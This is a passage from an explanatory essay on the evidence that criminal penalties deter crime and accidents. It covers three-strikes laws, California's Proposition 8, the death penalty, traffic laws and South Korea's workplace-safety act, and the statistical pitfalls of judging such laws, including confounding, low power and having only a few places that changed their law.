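Together, these two changes can increase violent crime. For example, 1,000 offenders facing a third strike might each have committed another crime without the law, with 200 of those crimes violent. If the law deters 28% of these offenders, 720 still offend. If the violent share rises from 20% to 29%, about 209 of their crimes are violent, so violent crime rises slightly even though total crime falls by 28%. If the violent share had started above about 23% and risen by the same nine percentage points, violent crime would have fallen too, though by a smaller percentage than other crime.

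Iyengar also found that some offenders who faced a second or third strike moved to nearby states with milder laws and committed crimes there. Those crimes offset part of California's reduction in crime.

Other studies of the same law reached different conclusions. Iyengar describes one that compared counties enforcing it strictly with more lenient counties and found a negligible effect on crime. Another compared states and found little change in overall crime but significantly more murders. Estimates for this one law, among the harshest in the United States, range from almost no deterrence to a fall of more than a quarter.

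Severe penalties can also backfire when the people who enforce them resist. Ross argued that police, prosecutors and courts tend to resist punishments they consider extreme, and pointed out that British courts around 1800 often passed death sentences that the authorities seldom carried out. If a legislature raises the sentence for an offence from 5 years to 20, but juries become so reluctant to convict that the chance of punishment falls from 40% to 10%, the expected sentence stays at two years.

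California enforced its three-strikes law strictly, partly because the law initially gave judges no discretion to set it aside. About two dozen states had adopted such laws by 1997, but Iyengar notes that many ignored theirs. Someone who studied only the text of those statutes would greatly overestimate the threat offenders faced.

### Certainty against severity

Durlauf and Nagin see overwhelming evidence that punishment can deter crime, but little evidence that making it more severe has a strong effect. They find much stronger evidence that making punishment more certain deters crime. Most of it comes from studies of policing, which consistently find less crime where there are more police. Some of these studies use natural experiments, such as terrorism alerts that suddenly put more officers on the streets. Durlauf and Nagin conclude that governments could probably reduce crime without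 spending more if they shortened sentences and spent the savings on policing. They call these conclusions tentative.

Roodman, who reviewed the research for Open Philanthropy, a funder of criminal justice reform, concludes more bluntly that tougher sentences "hardly deter crime". His evidence includes Ross's work on drunk driving. Finland raised its maximum sentence from two years to four in 1950, and to eight for fatal accidents in 1957. Neither change produced an obvious drop in deaths or accidents. Tougher penalties in Chicago and New South Wales did no better.

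Ross's explanation was that severity matters less when punishment is unlikely. If the chance of punishment is 1%, adding a year to the sentence adds less than four days to the expected sentence, while at 50% it adds six months. This could help explain why the Italian prisoners seem to have responded so strongly, since the police tend to know where to look for a recently released offender and the suspended sentence was fixed in advance. Ross's explanation also implies that raising certainty and raising severity complement each other, because a longer sentence deters more once people expect to get caught.

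Certainty of punishment is difficult to maintain. In 1975, the chief constable of Cheshire in north-west England ordered his officers to give a breath test after every accident and traffic offence between 10pm and 2am. Motoring organizations and local politicians protested, and the experiment lasted a month. Night-time accidents appeared to fall, although the numbers were noisy, and the improvement soon disappeared.

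Even when authorities punish reliably, the results vary. Hawaii's HOPE programme swiftly and predictably punished people who broke the terms of their probation. After a year, 21% of participants had been arrested again, compared with 47% of people under ordinary probation. Researchers then ran a randomized trial with about 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, where 40% were arrested again under the programme and 44% without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the programme did not clearly reduce new convictions. A trial in Delaware also found almost no effect on arrests. The researchers and the programme's founders disagree about why Hawaii did so much better. Roodman adds that probation violations are much easier to detect than most crimes.

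The evidence against relying on severity is therefore more consistent than the evidence that certainty always works. Even the best-designed studies deserve some caution. Roodman obtained or reconstructed the data for eight of the three dozen studies in his review and reran the analyses. He found significant problems in seven, and in four the problems were serious enough to change his interpretation of the result.

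## Checking for confounding

A re-analysis can overturn a published estimate by showing that something besides the penalty changed at the same time and affected the outcome. Such a confounder can be hard to spot even in a careful study. Two economists studying California's Proposition 8 compared the crimes it covered with two kinds of crime it did not affect, but three criminologists still found another explanation for the economists' result.

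### Longer terms for people already bound for prison

In June 1982, California voters passed Proposition 8, which required courts to lengthen the sentences of repeat offenders convicted of willful homicide, forcible rape, robbery, aggravated assault with a firearm, or burglary of a home. In *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, Kessler and Levitt (1998) recognized that such a law could separate deterrence from incapacitation, because the people it punished more harshly would have gone to prison anyway.

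Suppose a robber would have served four years under the old law and serves seven under the new one. He is in prison for the first four years either way, so the new law prevents no crime by keeping him there during that time. If robberies fall during those years, it must be because other people fear the longer sentence. From the fifth year on, incapacitation also reduces robberies.

This reasoning fails if courts also start imprisoning people who would otherwise have stayed free, because incapacitation then begins at once. According to *Sentence Enhancements Reduce Crime* (1998), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, Proposition 8 did not change the size of the prison population in its first few years.

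Kessler and Levitt also had to rule out other reasons for a fall in crime. They compared the covered crimes with similar ones that the law left out, such as burglary of shops and offices, assault without a firearm, and larceny. They then made the same comparison for the rest of the United States and subtracted it. Economists call this a triple difference. With invented figures, it works like this:

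| Change in crime | Covered crimes | Other crimes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | −12% | −4% | −8 points |
| Rest of the country | −5% | −2% | −3 points |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −5 points |

Subtracting the change in other crimes removes the effect of a recession that raised every kind of crime in California by the same percentage. Subtracting the change in the rest of the country removes the effect of a national decline in robbery. The estimate is still wrong if something else affected only the covered crimes and only in California, such as a state campaign against home burglary.

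The reported effect shrank between versions. In the working paper's abstract, covered crimes fell by more than 10% in the first year and by roughly 20–40% within three years, relative to crimes the law did not cover. NBER's October 1998 summary reports a fall of 8% after three years and 20% after seven. The article Kessler and Levitt published in 1999 reports 4% after one year and 8% after three, so the three-year estimate dropped to between a fifth and two-fifths of its original size. The choice of comparison may explain part of the drop, since the working paper's abstract mentions only the crimes the law did not cover, while the summary also mentions a comparison with the rest of the country. In the invented table, adding that second comparison cuts the estimate from 8 points to 5.

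### A fall that began before the law

Kessler and Levitt had used crime figures from odd-numbered years only. Webster, Doob and Zimring (2006), in *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California*, added the even years. They also examined monthly figures for homicide, rape, robbery, burglary and aggravated assault in California's nine largest cities from 1978 to 1989. Crime had started to fall in January 1981, 17 months before the vote, and did not fall any faster afterwards.

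Invented figures show how leaving out every second year can hide this.

| | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime index, odd years only | 96 | | 98 | | 88 |
| Crime index, all years | 96 | 99 | 98 | 93 | 88 |

Data for every year show that crime was already falling by 1981, before a law passed in 1982. Crime then dropped by 5 points in 1982, when the law applied for about half the year, and by another 5 in 1983, when it applied throughout. If the law had caused the fall, the drop in 1983 should have been larger. The law looks like the obvious cause when the data include only odd years, because crime then seems to rise until 1981 and drop by 10 points afterward.

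Researchers can check for this problem with a placebo test, in which they repeat the calculation as if the law had taken effect on an earlier date. If the false date also produces an "effect", the method is picking up something other than the law. A before-and-after comparison of these cities would have shown such an effect for a false date in early 1981.

A simple graph can help too. Maryland shortened its recommended sentences for some crimes in 2001, and two criminologists calculated that people convicted of those crimes then reoffended less than others did, by a statistically significant margin. Roodman saw no clear change in their graph around the date of the revision and was not fully persuaded.

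An earlier decline would invalidate Kessler and Levitt's estimate if the covered crimes in California had already begun to fall relative to the others. If all crime, in California and elsewhere, had turned down in 1981, the triple difference would have subtracted the decline. There were only two odd years from 1978 until the vote, 1979 and 1981, which is too few to tell whether a relative decline had begun. Webster and colleagues also questioned whether the two comparison groups were similar enough to the covered crimes.

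Levitt defended the original finding in a reply in the same journal, *The Case of the Critics Who Missed the Point*. The economist Steven Raphael, who commented on the exchange, supported the critics.

Proposition 8 is therefore weak evidence that longer sentences deter crime. It is not evidence that they don't, because crime might have levelled off in 1982 without the law, and a decline that was already under way could easily hide an effect of a few percent. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which campaigns for tougher sentencing, was still citing the original article in 2025, in a brief to a California court.

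The idea behind the study is still useful, and Abrams applied it to several states in *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration using Sentencing Enhancements* (2012). Many states had passed laws at different times that added prison time for carrying a gun during a felony. A single event, such as a recession, cannot easily explain a fall in gun robberies that begins in each state just after that state's law. Abrams estimated that the average law reduced gun robberies by about 5% within three years. States might still have passed these laws when gun crime was unusually high and about to fall anyway, so earlier trends need checking here too.

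Losing Proposition 8 as evidence matters because there was already little evidence that harsher penalties deter crime, as Durlauf and Nagin found. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Criminal Deterrence*, a later review of economists' research.

### When fines and policing change together

In other cases, the outcome clearly improves just after the law takes effect, but the law has changed several things at once. A new Czech traffic law multiplied fines, introduced penalty points and gave the traffic police more powers. In *A radical change in traffic law*, Montag used neighbouring countries as the comparison group and estimated that road deaths fell by 33.3% in the first three months, or 127 lives saved (95% confidence interval 51 to 204).

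Comparing countries cannot show which part of the Czech law saved those lives, because higher fines, the risk of losing a licence and greater police powers all took effect on the same day. A legislator who copied only the fines would have no reason to expect a 33% fall.

The improvement also disappeared after the first year, when Montag's estimates of the effect are around zero. Someone who evaluated the law after three months and assumed the gain would last would have credited it with saving about 500 lives a year.

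Montag found in data on police activity that the police gradually devoted fewer resources to traffic enforcement, which he suggests may explain why the effect faded. If so, the higher fines did little once drivers were less likely to pay them, which fits the broader evidence that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. But drivers may also have overestimated the risk at first and then corrected their estimate, as Ross suspected of British drivers after 1967. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could compare regions where the police kept up enforcement with regions where they did not. If deaths rose again in both, weaker enforcement could not be the main reason.

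China's first national road safety law, which took effect in May 2004, introduced penalty points and compulsory insurance, banned drink-driving, and made motorists automatically liable for hitting a pedestrian unless the pedestrian had broken traffic rules. Government spending on public security also nearly doubled after 2003. *Deadlier Road Accidents* (Ho and Aney, 2018) therefore estimates the combined effect of the reform and does not try to isolate the effect of the penalties.

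Ho and Aney had no unaffected province to use as a comparison, because the law applied nationwide. Instead, they compared road accidents with fires other than vehicle fires. The law could not have affected these fires, but both kinds of accident probably reflected the same economic boom and the same local attitudes to safety. The comparison also helped to correct for undercounting. Chinese officials' promotions depended on keeping accidental deaths below a ceiling, which gave them a reason to undercount deaths of both kinds. If officials undercounted both equally, the errors cancel out. Ho and Aney also adjusted for when each province introduced its ceilings, and their results held.

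Accidents and casualties both fell after the law, but deaths per accident rose. News reports had claimed that some Chinese drivers deliberately killed people they had hit, because compensation for a death could cost less than lifelong care. Ho and Aney tested this claim by checking two of its implications. If drivers were doing this, injuries per accident should have fallen, but they rose. Deaths per accident should also have risen most in provinces with expensive health care, but they did not.

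A simpler explanation is that careful drivers responded more than reckless ones. Suppose careful drivers have 800 accidents a year with 8 deaths, and reckless drivers have 200 accidents with 20 deaths. If the law halves the careful drivers' accidents and deaths but cuts the reckless drivers' by only a tenth, total accidents fall from 1,000 to 580 and deaths fall from 28 to 22, yet deaths per accident rise from 2.8% to 3.8%. An evaluator who looked only at deaths per accident would wrongly conclude that the law had made driving more dangerous.

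### Estimates that change sign

Estimates of deterrence also depend on a study's specification, which is the researchers' choice of which years to include, what to control for, and what mathematical form to give the relationship. If equally reasonable specifications produce opposite results, none of those results is reliable.

Research on the death penalty has had this problem for half a century. Fagan's (2006) *Death and Deterrence Redux* recounts how the economist Isaac Ehrlich applied Becker's theory to American murder statistics in 1975. His result became popular as the slogan that one execution saves eight innocent lives. The Supreme Court cited his work a year later in the decision that restored capital punishment.

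Two other economists, Peter Passell and John Taylor, soon showed that the result relied heavily on the years 1963 to 1969. The evidence of deterrence disappeared when they changed the period or the mathematical form. Between 1963 and 1969, executions in the United States all but stopped and murder rose steeply. But so did robbery and car theft, for which hardly anyone risked execution. These crimes serve as placebo outcomes, which the penalty should not affect. If a placebo outcome changes along with the outcome of interest, something else is probably driving both.

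Ehrlich also used national totals. If one state executed fewer people and murders rose in another, those totals would suggest deterrence where none existed. More than a dozen newer studies used more recent and often more detailed data, and most found deterrence. In 2004, Joanna Shepherd, who co-wrote several of them, told a congressional committee that each execution prevents between 3 and 18 murders.

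In 2005, John Donohue and Justin Wolfers reran the leading studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. When they made modest changes to the samples or the control variables, some estimates of lives saved fell to zero and others became estimates of additional murders. They concluded that the evidence did not even establish whether the death penalty raised or lowered the number of murders. They also noted that Canada's murder rate had risen and fallen much like the American rate, although Canada had executed nobody since 1962. Some of the researchers they criticised stood by their results.

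The estimates are fragile partly because executions are rare. In a country with 16,000 murders and 50 executions a year, preventing three murders per execution would lower the total by only about 1%. A drug epidemic can change the murder rate by far more than that, and Fagan criticises the newer studies for leaving such epidemics out. He also objects that a few unusual states and years had too much influence on the results.

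A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this research in 2012. It concluded that the studies do not show whether capital punishment reduces murder, increases it or has no effect, and that policymakers should not rely on them. Opponents of the death penalty sometimes claim more than the committee's report supports. Stanford Law School's *The Shibboleth Of Proposition 66’s Death Penalty Deterrence Argument*, a commentary on a 2016 ballot measure in California, cites the report while calling deterrence a myth.

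### What else changes around a safety law

Legislatures often pass safety laws after a disaster, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. Suppose refineries in a country have 9, 11, 10 and 10 deaths in four successive years, and then an explosion brings the fifth year's total to 20. Parliament passes a law, and 10 people die the following year. Deaths have halved, but only because they have returned to their usual level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To detect it, researchers need enough years of data to show what a normal year looks like, and they should check whether the result holds without the disaster year. They can also look at countries that had a similar disaster and did not change the law.

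The amount of dangerous activity may also change. Fewer builders die when there is less building, so the construction slump that followed Korea's penalties for workplace deaths makes the penalties' effect harder to judge. Dividing deaths by hours worked corrects for the change in activity, but it can also hide a real effect, because a strict law may save lives by making firms abandon dangerous projects. Researchers should report both the number of deaths and the rate. If both fall, they can check whether activity also dropped in a similar industry that the law did not cover, which would make the economy the more likely cause of the drop in activity.

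Publicity and enforcement usually peak when a law is new. Records of inspections, prosecutions and police hours show whether enforcement changed, and several more years of data show whether any improvement outlasted the publicity. Comparing places that enforced the same law strictly with places that enforced it loosely also helps.

A law can change what people report without changing their behavior. In China, the compulsory insurance cost drivers more after an accident, so they had a reason to settle minor accidents privately. Recorded accidents could have fallen even if driving was no safer. Deaths are harder to conceal than minor accidents, so a fall in deaths is better evidence of safer driving than a fall in reported accidents.

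Measurement can also mislead when nobody hides anything. Roodman points out that prisoners released early often spend longer on parole, where missing an appointment or failing a drug test can send them back to prison. A study that counts returns to prison as reoffending may therefore find that early release increases crime when it has only increased supervision. Comparing different measures of reoffending exposes this problem. In the mid-1990s, California returned far more released prisoners to prison than six other large states did, but did not stand out in rearrests or reconvictions.

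Firms may also respond before a law takes effect. If they install safety equipment as soon as a bill looks likely to pass, deaths fall early and a before-and-after comparison understates the law's effect. If they rush to finish dangerous projects before the deadline, deaths rise just before the law and the comparison overstates its effect. Researchers can deal with both problems by leaving out the months between the bill's introduction and the law's start date. Anticipation can look just like an earlier trend, so it matters when the change began. Anticipation could explain the fall in California's crime from January 1981 only if offenders reacted to Proposition 8 almost a year and a half before the vote.

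Offenders can shift their activity into the comparison group, as firms can by handing dangerous jobs to subcontractors. Proposition 8 raised sentences for burgling homes but not offices. Suppose there were 1,000 burglaries of each kind, and 100 burglars each responded by burgling an office instead of a home. Home burglaries would fall to 900 and office burglaries would rise to 1,100. A difference-in-differences analysis would estimate that the law prevented 200 burglaries, although the total was still 2,000. Researchers can detect this error by adding the two groups together. They can also choose a comparison group that displaced activity is unlikely to reach, such as burglaries in a distant state.

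## Judging evidence from few events, firms and places

Even if researchers have ruled out every confounder, their estimate can still be wrong by chance if they have too few harmful events, too few firms, or too few places that changed their law. Having many of one does not make up for having few of another. For example, researchers studying a law that covers three mining companies in one country might have records of thousands of injuries, but only three companies responded to the law and only one country passed it.

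### Too few incidents

Suppose an industry has 4 serious incidents a year and a new penalty halves that rate. Researchers would expect 12 incidents in the three years before the law and 6 in the three years after. If the penalty did nothing, each of the 18 incidents would be as likely to fall before the law as after it. An exact two-sided test calculates the probability that chance alone would divide 18 incidents at least this unevenly, in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if that probability is below 5%.

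| Incidents before | Incidents after | Apparent fall | Probability by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 50% | 24% |
| 13 | 5 | 62% | 10% |
| 14 | 4 | 71% | 3% |

Even the expected result, 12 incidents followed by 6, is not statistically significant. The split has to be at least 14 to 4, and a penalty that truly halves the rate produces such a split only about 23% of the time, so the study's statistical power is about 23%. Researchers often aim for 80%, which here would take about 12 years of data before the law and another 12 after it. Over 24 years, other changes in the industry would make confounding hard to rule out.

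A finding of "no significant change" is therefore weak evidence that the penalty failed. It would occur 77% of the time if the penalty halved incidents and 97% of the time if it did nothing. The second figure is not exactly 95% because incidents come in whole numbers. A reader who gave the two possibilities even odds would lower the probability that the penalty halved incidents from 50% to 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.97), or about 44%.

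The counts are more informative than the verdict. A split of 12 and 6 is about 2.8 times as likely if the penalty halves the rate as if it does nothing, so it should raise the same reader's probability from 50% to about 73%. A researcher who reported only "no significant change" would lead that reader to lower that probability instead. The effect remains very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for these counts runs from a fall of 85% to a rise of 44%. Such an interval would help readers judge any null result, including the one from Korea's penalties for workplace deaths.

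Sometimes there are no accidents to count. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. So n years without an accident are still compatible with a rate of up to 3/n a year, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten years without an accident are compatible with 0.3 accidents a year, or roughly one every three years.

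A decade without a disaster can also follow a law that has no effect. If an industry averaged one disaster every ten years before the law and the law changes nothing, the chance of no disaster in the next ten years is 37%. Showing that the rate is below one a century would take 300 years without a disaster, or ten such years at each of 30 plants whose accidents have unrelated causes. For the same reason, the lack of a repeat offence after a single prosecution, such as China's prosecution of the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui, is weak evidence of deterrence.

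### Too few firms

The coin-toss calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but incidents at the same firm often share a cause, such as an old design or a careless manager. Suppose one firm had 9 of the 12 incidents before the law and then replaced its head of safety for unrelated reasons. Incidents across the industry could halve even if the penalty had no effect, so researchers should also check how many firms improved.

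With five firms, a result is not significant at the 5% level even if all five improve. If the penalty did nothing and each firm were equally likely to get better or worse, all five would move in the same direction 2 times in 32, or 6.25% of the time. With six firms the figure is 2 in 64, or about 3%, so a significant result requires at least six firms, and with only six, all must improve. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) gives the same minimum for a family of tests that also account for the size of each firm's change.

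Researchers can draw conclusions from fewer firms if they use firms the law doesn't cover to estimate how much safety normally varies from year to year. They must then assume that safety varies equally at the covered firms, which is doubtful when the law singles out the largest or most dangerous firms.

### When one state changes its law

A study can include a million people but only one change in the law. Ordinary standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, can then make the result look far more certain than it is.

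Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, used imaginary laws to test how often the usual method finds effects that don't exist. They took 21 years of data on the wages of about 540,000 American women, picked 25 states and a starting year at random, and estimated the effect of a law that was never passed. They repeated this hundreds of times. A sound method would find a significant effect in about 5% of the runs, but the usual method found one in 67.5%. The rate was still about 44% after allowing for shocks that everyone in a state shares in a given year.

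The false findings arose because wages change slowly. A state with unusually high wages one year tends to have high wages the next, but the usual formula treats each year as independent evidence. A chance run of high-wage years after an imaginary law then looks like strong evidence that the law raised wages. When the imaginary laws switched on and off at random, the share of false findings dropped to 5%. Accident and crime rates can drift in the same way. Of 65 published studies open to this error, Bertrand and colleagues found that only 5 had tried to correct for it.

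One remedy is to average each state's data into one figure for the years before the law and another for the years after it. Bertrand and colleagues found that this works even with about ten states, provided the test also accounts for how few there are. But they assigned an imaginary law to half of their states, and averaging does not help if only one state changed its law.

Conley and Taber (2011) explain in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* why adding more comparison states does not solve this either. More states give a better picture of what happened elsewhere, but any chance event in the state that changed its law still distorts the estimate of the law's effect. The standard correction estimates the size of such events from how much the states with the new law differ from one another. With only one such state, there is nothing to compare,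 so the formula treats its chance variation as zero. In 84% of Conley and Taber's simulations of this case, the correction found an effect that did not exist. Even with five such states, Alvarez and colleagues found false effects in 15% of their simulations.

A real example is Georgia's HOPE scholarship, which has paid college tuition for students with good grades since 1993. Conley and Taber compared Georgia with 40 other states and the District of Columbia, using data on almost 35,000 young people, and estimated that the programme raised college attendance by 7.8 percentage points. The standard correction gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points. Their own method, which estimates chance variation from the comparison states, gave an interval of −1 to 21 points, so the data could not rule out no effect.

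That method works much like a permutation test. The researcher pretends that each comparison state in turn passed the law, calculates an "effect" for each, and checks where the effect for the state that did pass it ranks. If the law had no effect, that state should rank first among 42 only about 2% of the time.

A permutation test needs about 20 comparison states before any result can be significant at the 5% level. With only nine, the state that changed its law would show the largest effect by chance one time in ten, even if the law did nothing. The test also assumes that chance affects all states equally, but rates vary more in small states. It will therefore produce false positives too often if a small state changed its law, and miss real effects too often if a large state did. Researchers can adjust for population, or calculate how much more variable that state's rate would have to be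 than the others' before the result stopped being significant.

A permutation test can't make up for missing information either. In Conley and Taber's simulations, their method detected a real effect only about 15% of the time when one group out of 100 changed its policy, compared with about 55% when five did.

Synthetic controls improve the comparison group. A researcher might find that a mixture of 60% Oregon and 40% Nevada closely matched California's accident rate before the law, and so compare California with that mixture rather than with the average of other states. The gap between them after the law is the estimated effect. To judge whether it is unusually large, the researcher can build a synthetic version of every other state and compare the gaps.

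When a synthetic control can draw on many states but has only a few years to match, some mixture of states will fit the past well by chance, and a gap will then appear after the law even if the law did nothing. A longer record reduces this risk and lets the researcher compare the new gap with the gaps in earlier years. But a single year's gap can't be significant at 5% without at least 20 years of data, and the state must not have become more volatile in the meantime. A synthetic control also can't remove a shock, such as a refinery closing, that hits only the state with the new law.

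Studies of California's Proposition 8 and three-strikes law rely on changes in a single state. Abrams's estimate for gun crimes has the advantage of drawing on several states.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

In the incident example, every study that finds a significant fall overstates it. The true fall is 50%, but only a split of 14 to 4 or wider counts as significant, so the smallest significant fall is 71%. The average significant fall is about 76%.

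Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this overstatement with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power, but it rises quickly once power falls below 50% and reaches about 2.5 at 17% power. Below 10% power, a significant estimate also has a serious chance of pointing in the wrong direction, so a penalty that slightly reduces accidents can appear to increase them.

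*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of Gelman and Carlin's approach, recommends reporting the smallest estimate that would have been significant, or correcting the estimate for the bias. In the incident example, the smallest significant estimate is the 71% fall. From that figure alone, a reader could tell that an estimated fall of 50% would not have been significant.

Research on American gun laws has this problem. Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, assigned imaginary laws to 3, 15 or 35 states in real data from 1979 to 2014. In some simulations they also changed the death rates to give the law a true effect equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year nationwide. Most of the usual statistical models detected that effect only about 10% of the time. When the law had no effect, several models still found one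 about half the time, ten times as often as they should have.

Selective publication makes the exaggeration worse. If 100 teams each studied a penalty that halves incidents, about 23 would find a significant fall. If journals published only those 23 studies, a reader would conclude that such penalties prevent three-quarters of incidents, and would see no sign of disagreement. Careful review of each study would not reveal the problem, because all 23 could be free of mistakes.

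Researchers also choose which of their own results to emphasize. Schell and colleagues describe gun-policy studies in which researchers had as many as 100 estimates of the same law's effect to choose from. A legislator should give more weight to a study whose researchers committed to one method before they saw the results.

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that only 49% of significant findings from economics experiments would be significant again if researchers repeated the experiments with the original sample sizes. Natural experiments, which provide most of the evidence about penalties, may have less power than randomized trials. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) calculates that doubling the samples in leading economics journals would raise the share of significant results by 17.3 percentage points for studies without randomization, but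 by only 7.2 points for randomized trials. The larger gain suggests that the studies without randomization had less power, because studies with high power gain little from more data. Researchers studying a penalty usually cannot double their sample, because no other states have passed the law.

### Counting near misses instead

When serious incidents are rare, researchers can measure something more common, such as near misses. Suppose an industry has about 12 serious incidents and 120 near misses in the three years before a penalty takes effect. If the penalty halves both, the next three years will have about 6 serious incidents and 60 near misses. A statistical test would almost certainly detect the fall in near misses.

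Near misses can stand in for serious accidents only if the two have the same causes. A penalty might lead a chemical plant to stop small leaks but leave in place a design flaw that could cause an explosion. Researchers should first check whether plants with more near misses also had more serious accidents before the law took effect.

The penalty can also change how many near misses people report, as these invented figures show.

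| | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| After a fine for failing to report | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| After prison terms for causing near misses | 100 | 25% | 25 |

The fine makes the industry safer, but reports rise by 26%. The prison terms only make employees keep quiet, so reports fall by half without making the industry safer. Someone who judged the two laws by reports would keep the prison terms and repeal the fine. The prison terms may even do harm, because engineers can't learn from near misses they never hear about.

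If near-miss reports halve after a law introduces penalties while deaths, which are harder to hide, stay the same, people are probably reporting fewer near misses. But with only a few deaths a year, chance could easily hide a real fall, so the comparison proves little. Automatic records, such as pressure readings from a tank, are better because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Anonymous surveys of workers before and after the law can also help.

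Inspection findings don't rely on the firm's honesty, but they depend on which plants inspectors visit. Suppose 10% of all plants break a safety rule, and 30% of the oldest plants do. If inspectors visited plants at random before the law and visit only the oldest ones afterwards, the share of failed inspections will triple even though no plant has changed. Researchers should use random inspections where they exist. They should also separate missing paperwork from faults that could hurt someone, since firms may fix the paperwork first.

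Safety spending is the easiest of these measures for a firm to inflate. After a new penalty, a company might spend $3 million more on "safety", but use $2 million of it to pay lawyers to document that it was careful. Testing hours and the number of safety engineers are somewhat harder to fake. These measures are most useful when they do not change. If a firm does no extra testing, hires no more safety engineers and delays no projects, the penalty has probably not made its projects safer, although it may have stopped the firm from starting others.

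### Pooling and prior evidence

Researchers can also get more events by combining industries. If ten industries each had 12 incidents before the law and 6 afterwards, the totals would be 120 and 60, enough to detect a halving. But opposite effects can cancel out in the total. If the penalty halved incidents in five industries and raised them by half in the other five, the total would stay at 120 and the penalty would appear to have no effect.

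Pooling also adds less evidence if the same law covered all ten industries from the same date, because the researcher still has only one change in the law to study. Industries that came under similar penalties at different times, or in different countries, provide more independent evidence.

Averaging published studies has a similar weakness. Schell and colleagues point out that gun-policy studies often use the same data and differ only in their statistical assumptions, so averaging their estimates mixes sound methods with unsound ones without adding new observations. The average will also exaggerate the effect if journals have published mainly significant results. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) explains how this exaggeration arises in single findings.

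Evidence from outside a study can show whether its result is plausible. Gelman and Carlin apply this to a survey of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48%. The difference was statistically significant, but other research on births rarely finds differences in the share of girls of more than about 1 percentage point. If the true difference were 1 point, significant results from a survey of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

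By the same reasoning, a halving of incidents seems optimistic. Even the threat of a third strike reduced arrests by only 17–20% in Helland and Tabarrok's study. If a penalty on firms reduced incidents by 20%, the counts in the example would be about 12 and 10, and the test would detect the fall roughly one time in twenty, only slightly more often than it would find an effect if the penalty did nothing. A significant fall of 75% in a study of that size would more likely reflect luck or confounding than the penalty's true effect.

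Bayesian methods combine prior evidence with new data and report how probable different effects are, rather than whether a result is statistically significant. Schell, Cefalu and Griffin used this approach to study state gun laws. They estimated that a restrictive combination of three laws is associated with 11% fewer firearm deaths than a permissive one, with a 0.98 probability of at least some reduction.

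The answer depends on the prior, especially when there is little data. If the incident example shows "no significant change", a sceptic who gave the penalty a 20% chance of halving incidents should lower that to 17%, and an optimist who gave it 80% should lower that to 76%. They would still disagree almost as much as before, so researchers should show their results under both priors.

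## What criminal penalties have done to firms and executives

Most of the evidence so far comes from drivers, burglars and released prisoners, and researchers have studied corporate offenders much less. Economists have barely tried to estimate what white-collar crime costs, and nobody gathers reports of it centrally. Economists also tend to disregard what is already known about how firms and taxpayers respond to environmental and tax enforcement.

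South Korea provides a fairly direct test of whether the threat of prison deters executives. Since January 2022, company heads there have faced prison under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act if they neglect safety and a worker dies. The Act covered large workplaces two years before small ones, so researchers can use the small ones as a comparison group.

### What the Act threatens

The Act followed public anger over workers' deaths, as Kang recounts in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (2022). In April 2020, a fire killed 38 people at a cold-storage warehouse under construction, twelve years after a similar fire killed 40. The owner and the builder faced little or no punishment because the dead worked for contractors. Korean legislators borrowed from Britain's corporate manslaughter law, which punishes only organizations, but also allowed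 punishment of the person in charge.

South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021, KLRI English translation) requires company heads to run a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, carry out government safety orders, and manage the company so that it complies with other safety laws. These duties also cover contractors' workers wherever the company actually controls the site or equipment.

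A breach is a crime under the Act only if it leads to a serious accident. The dollar figures below use the mid-2026 exchange rate.

| Result of the breach | Penalty for the person in charge | Penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|
| A death | At least 1 year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won ($670,000), or both | Fine of up to 5 billion won ($3.4 million) |
| Two or more serious injuries in one accident, or three or more cases of certain illnesses within a year | Up to 7 years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won ($67,000) | Fine of up to 1 billion won ($670,000) |

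The Act combines prison, fines and punitive damages. A company avoids the fine if it supervised its managers properly. A person who repeats the offence within five years can have their punishment increased by up to half. If the breach was intentional or grossly negligent, victims can also claim up to five times their loss.

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. It has covered smaller workplaces and projects since January 2024, but workplaces with fewer than five employees are exempt.

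### Deaths at covered and uncovered workplaces

Park, Woo and Lee used the phased start for a difference-in-differences study in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*. They compared covered and uncovered enterprises in national statistics from 2017 to 2023 and found no statistically significant nationwide fall in injuries or deaths. Occupational disease rates did fall significantly in construction.

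The fall in disease is weak evidence that the Act worked. Many occupational diseases take years to develop, so a change within two years may reflect fewer claims instead of healthier workers. A study that compares injuries, diseases and deaths across several industries is also likely to find a significant result somewhere by chance.

The study could also have missed a real effect on deaths. Small firms knew the Act would apply to them in 2024 and may have prepared early. Large companies were responsible for their contractors' workers from the start, and many contractors are presumably small firms. Both factors would have made the small firms in the comparison group safer and hidden part of the Act's effect.

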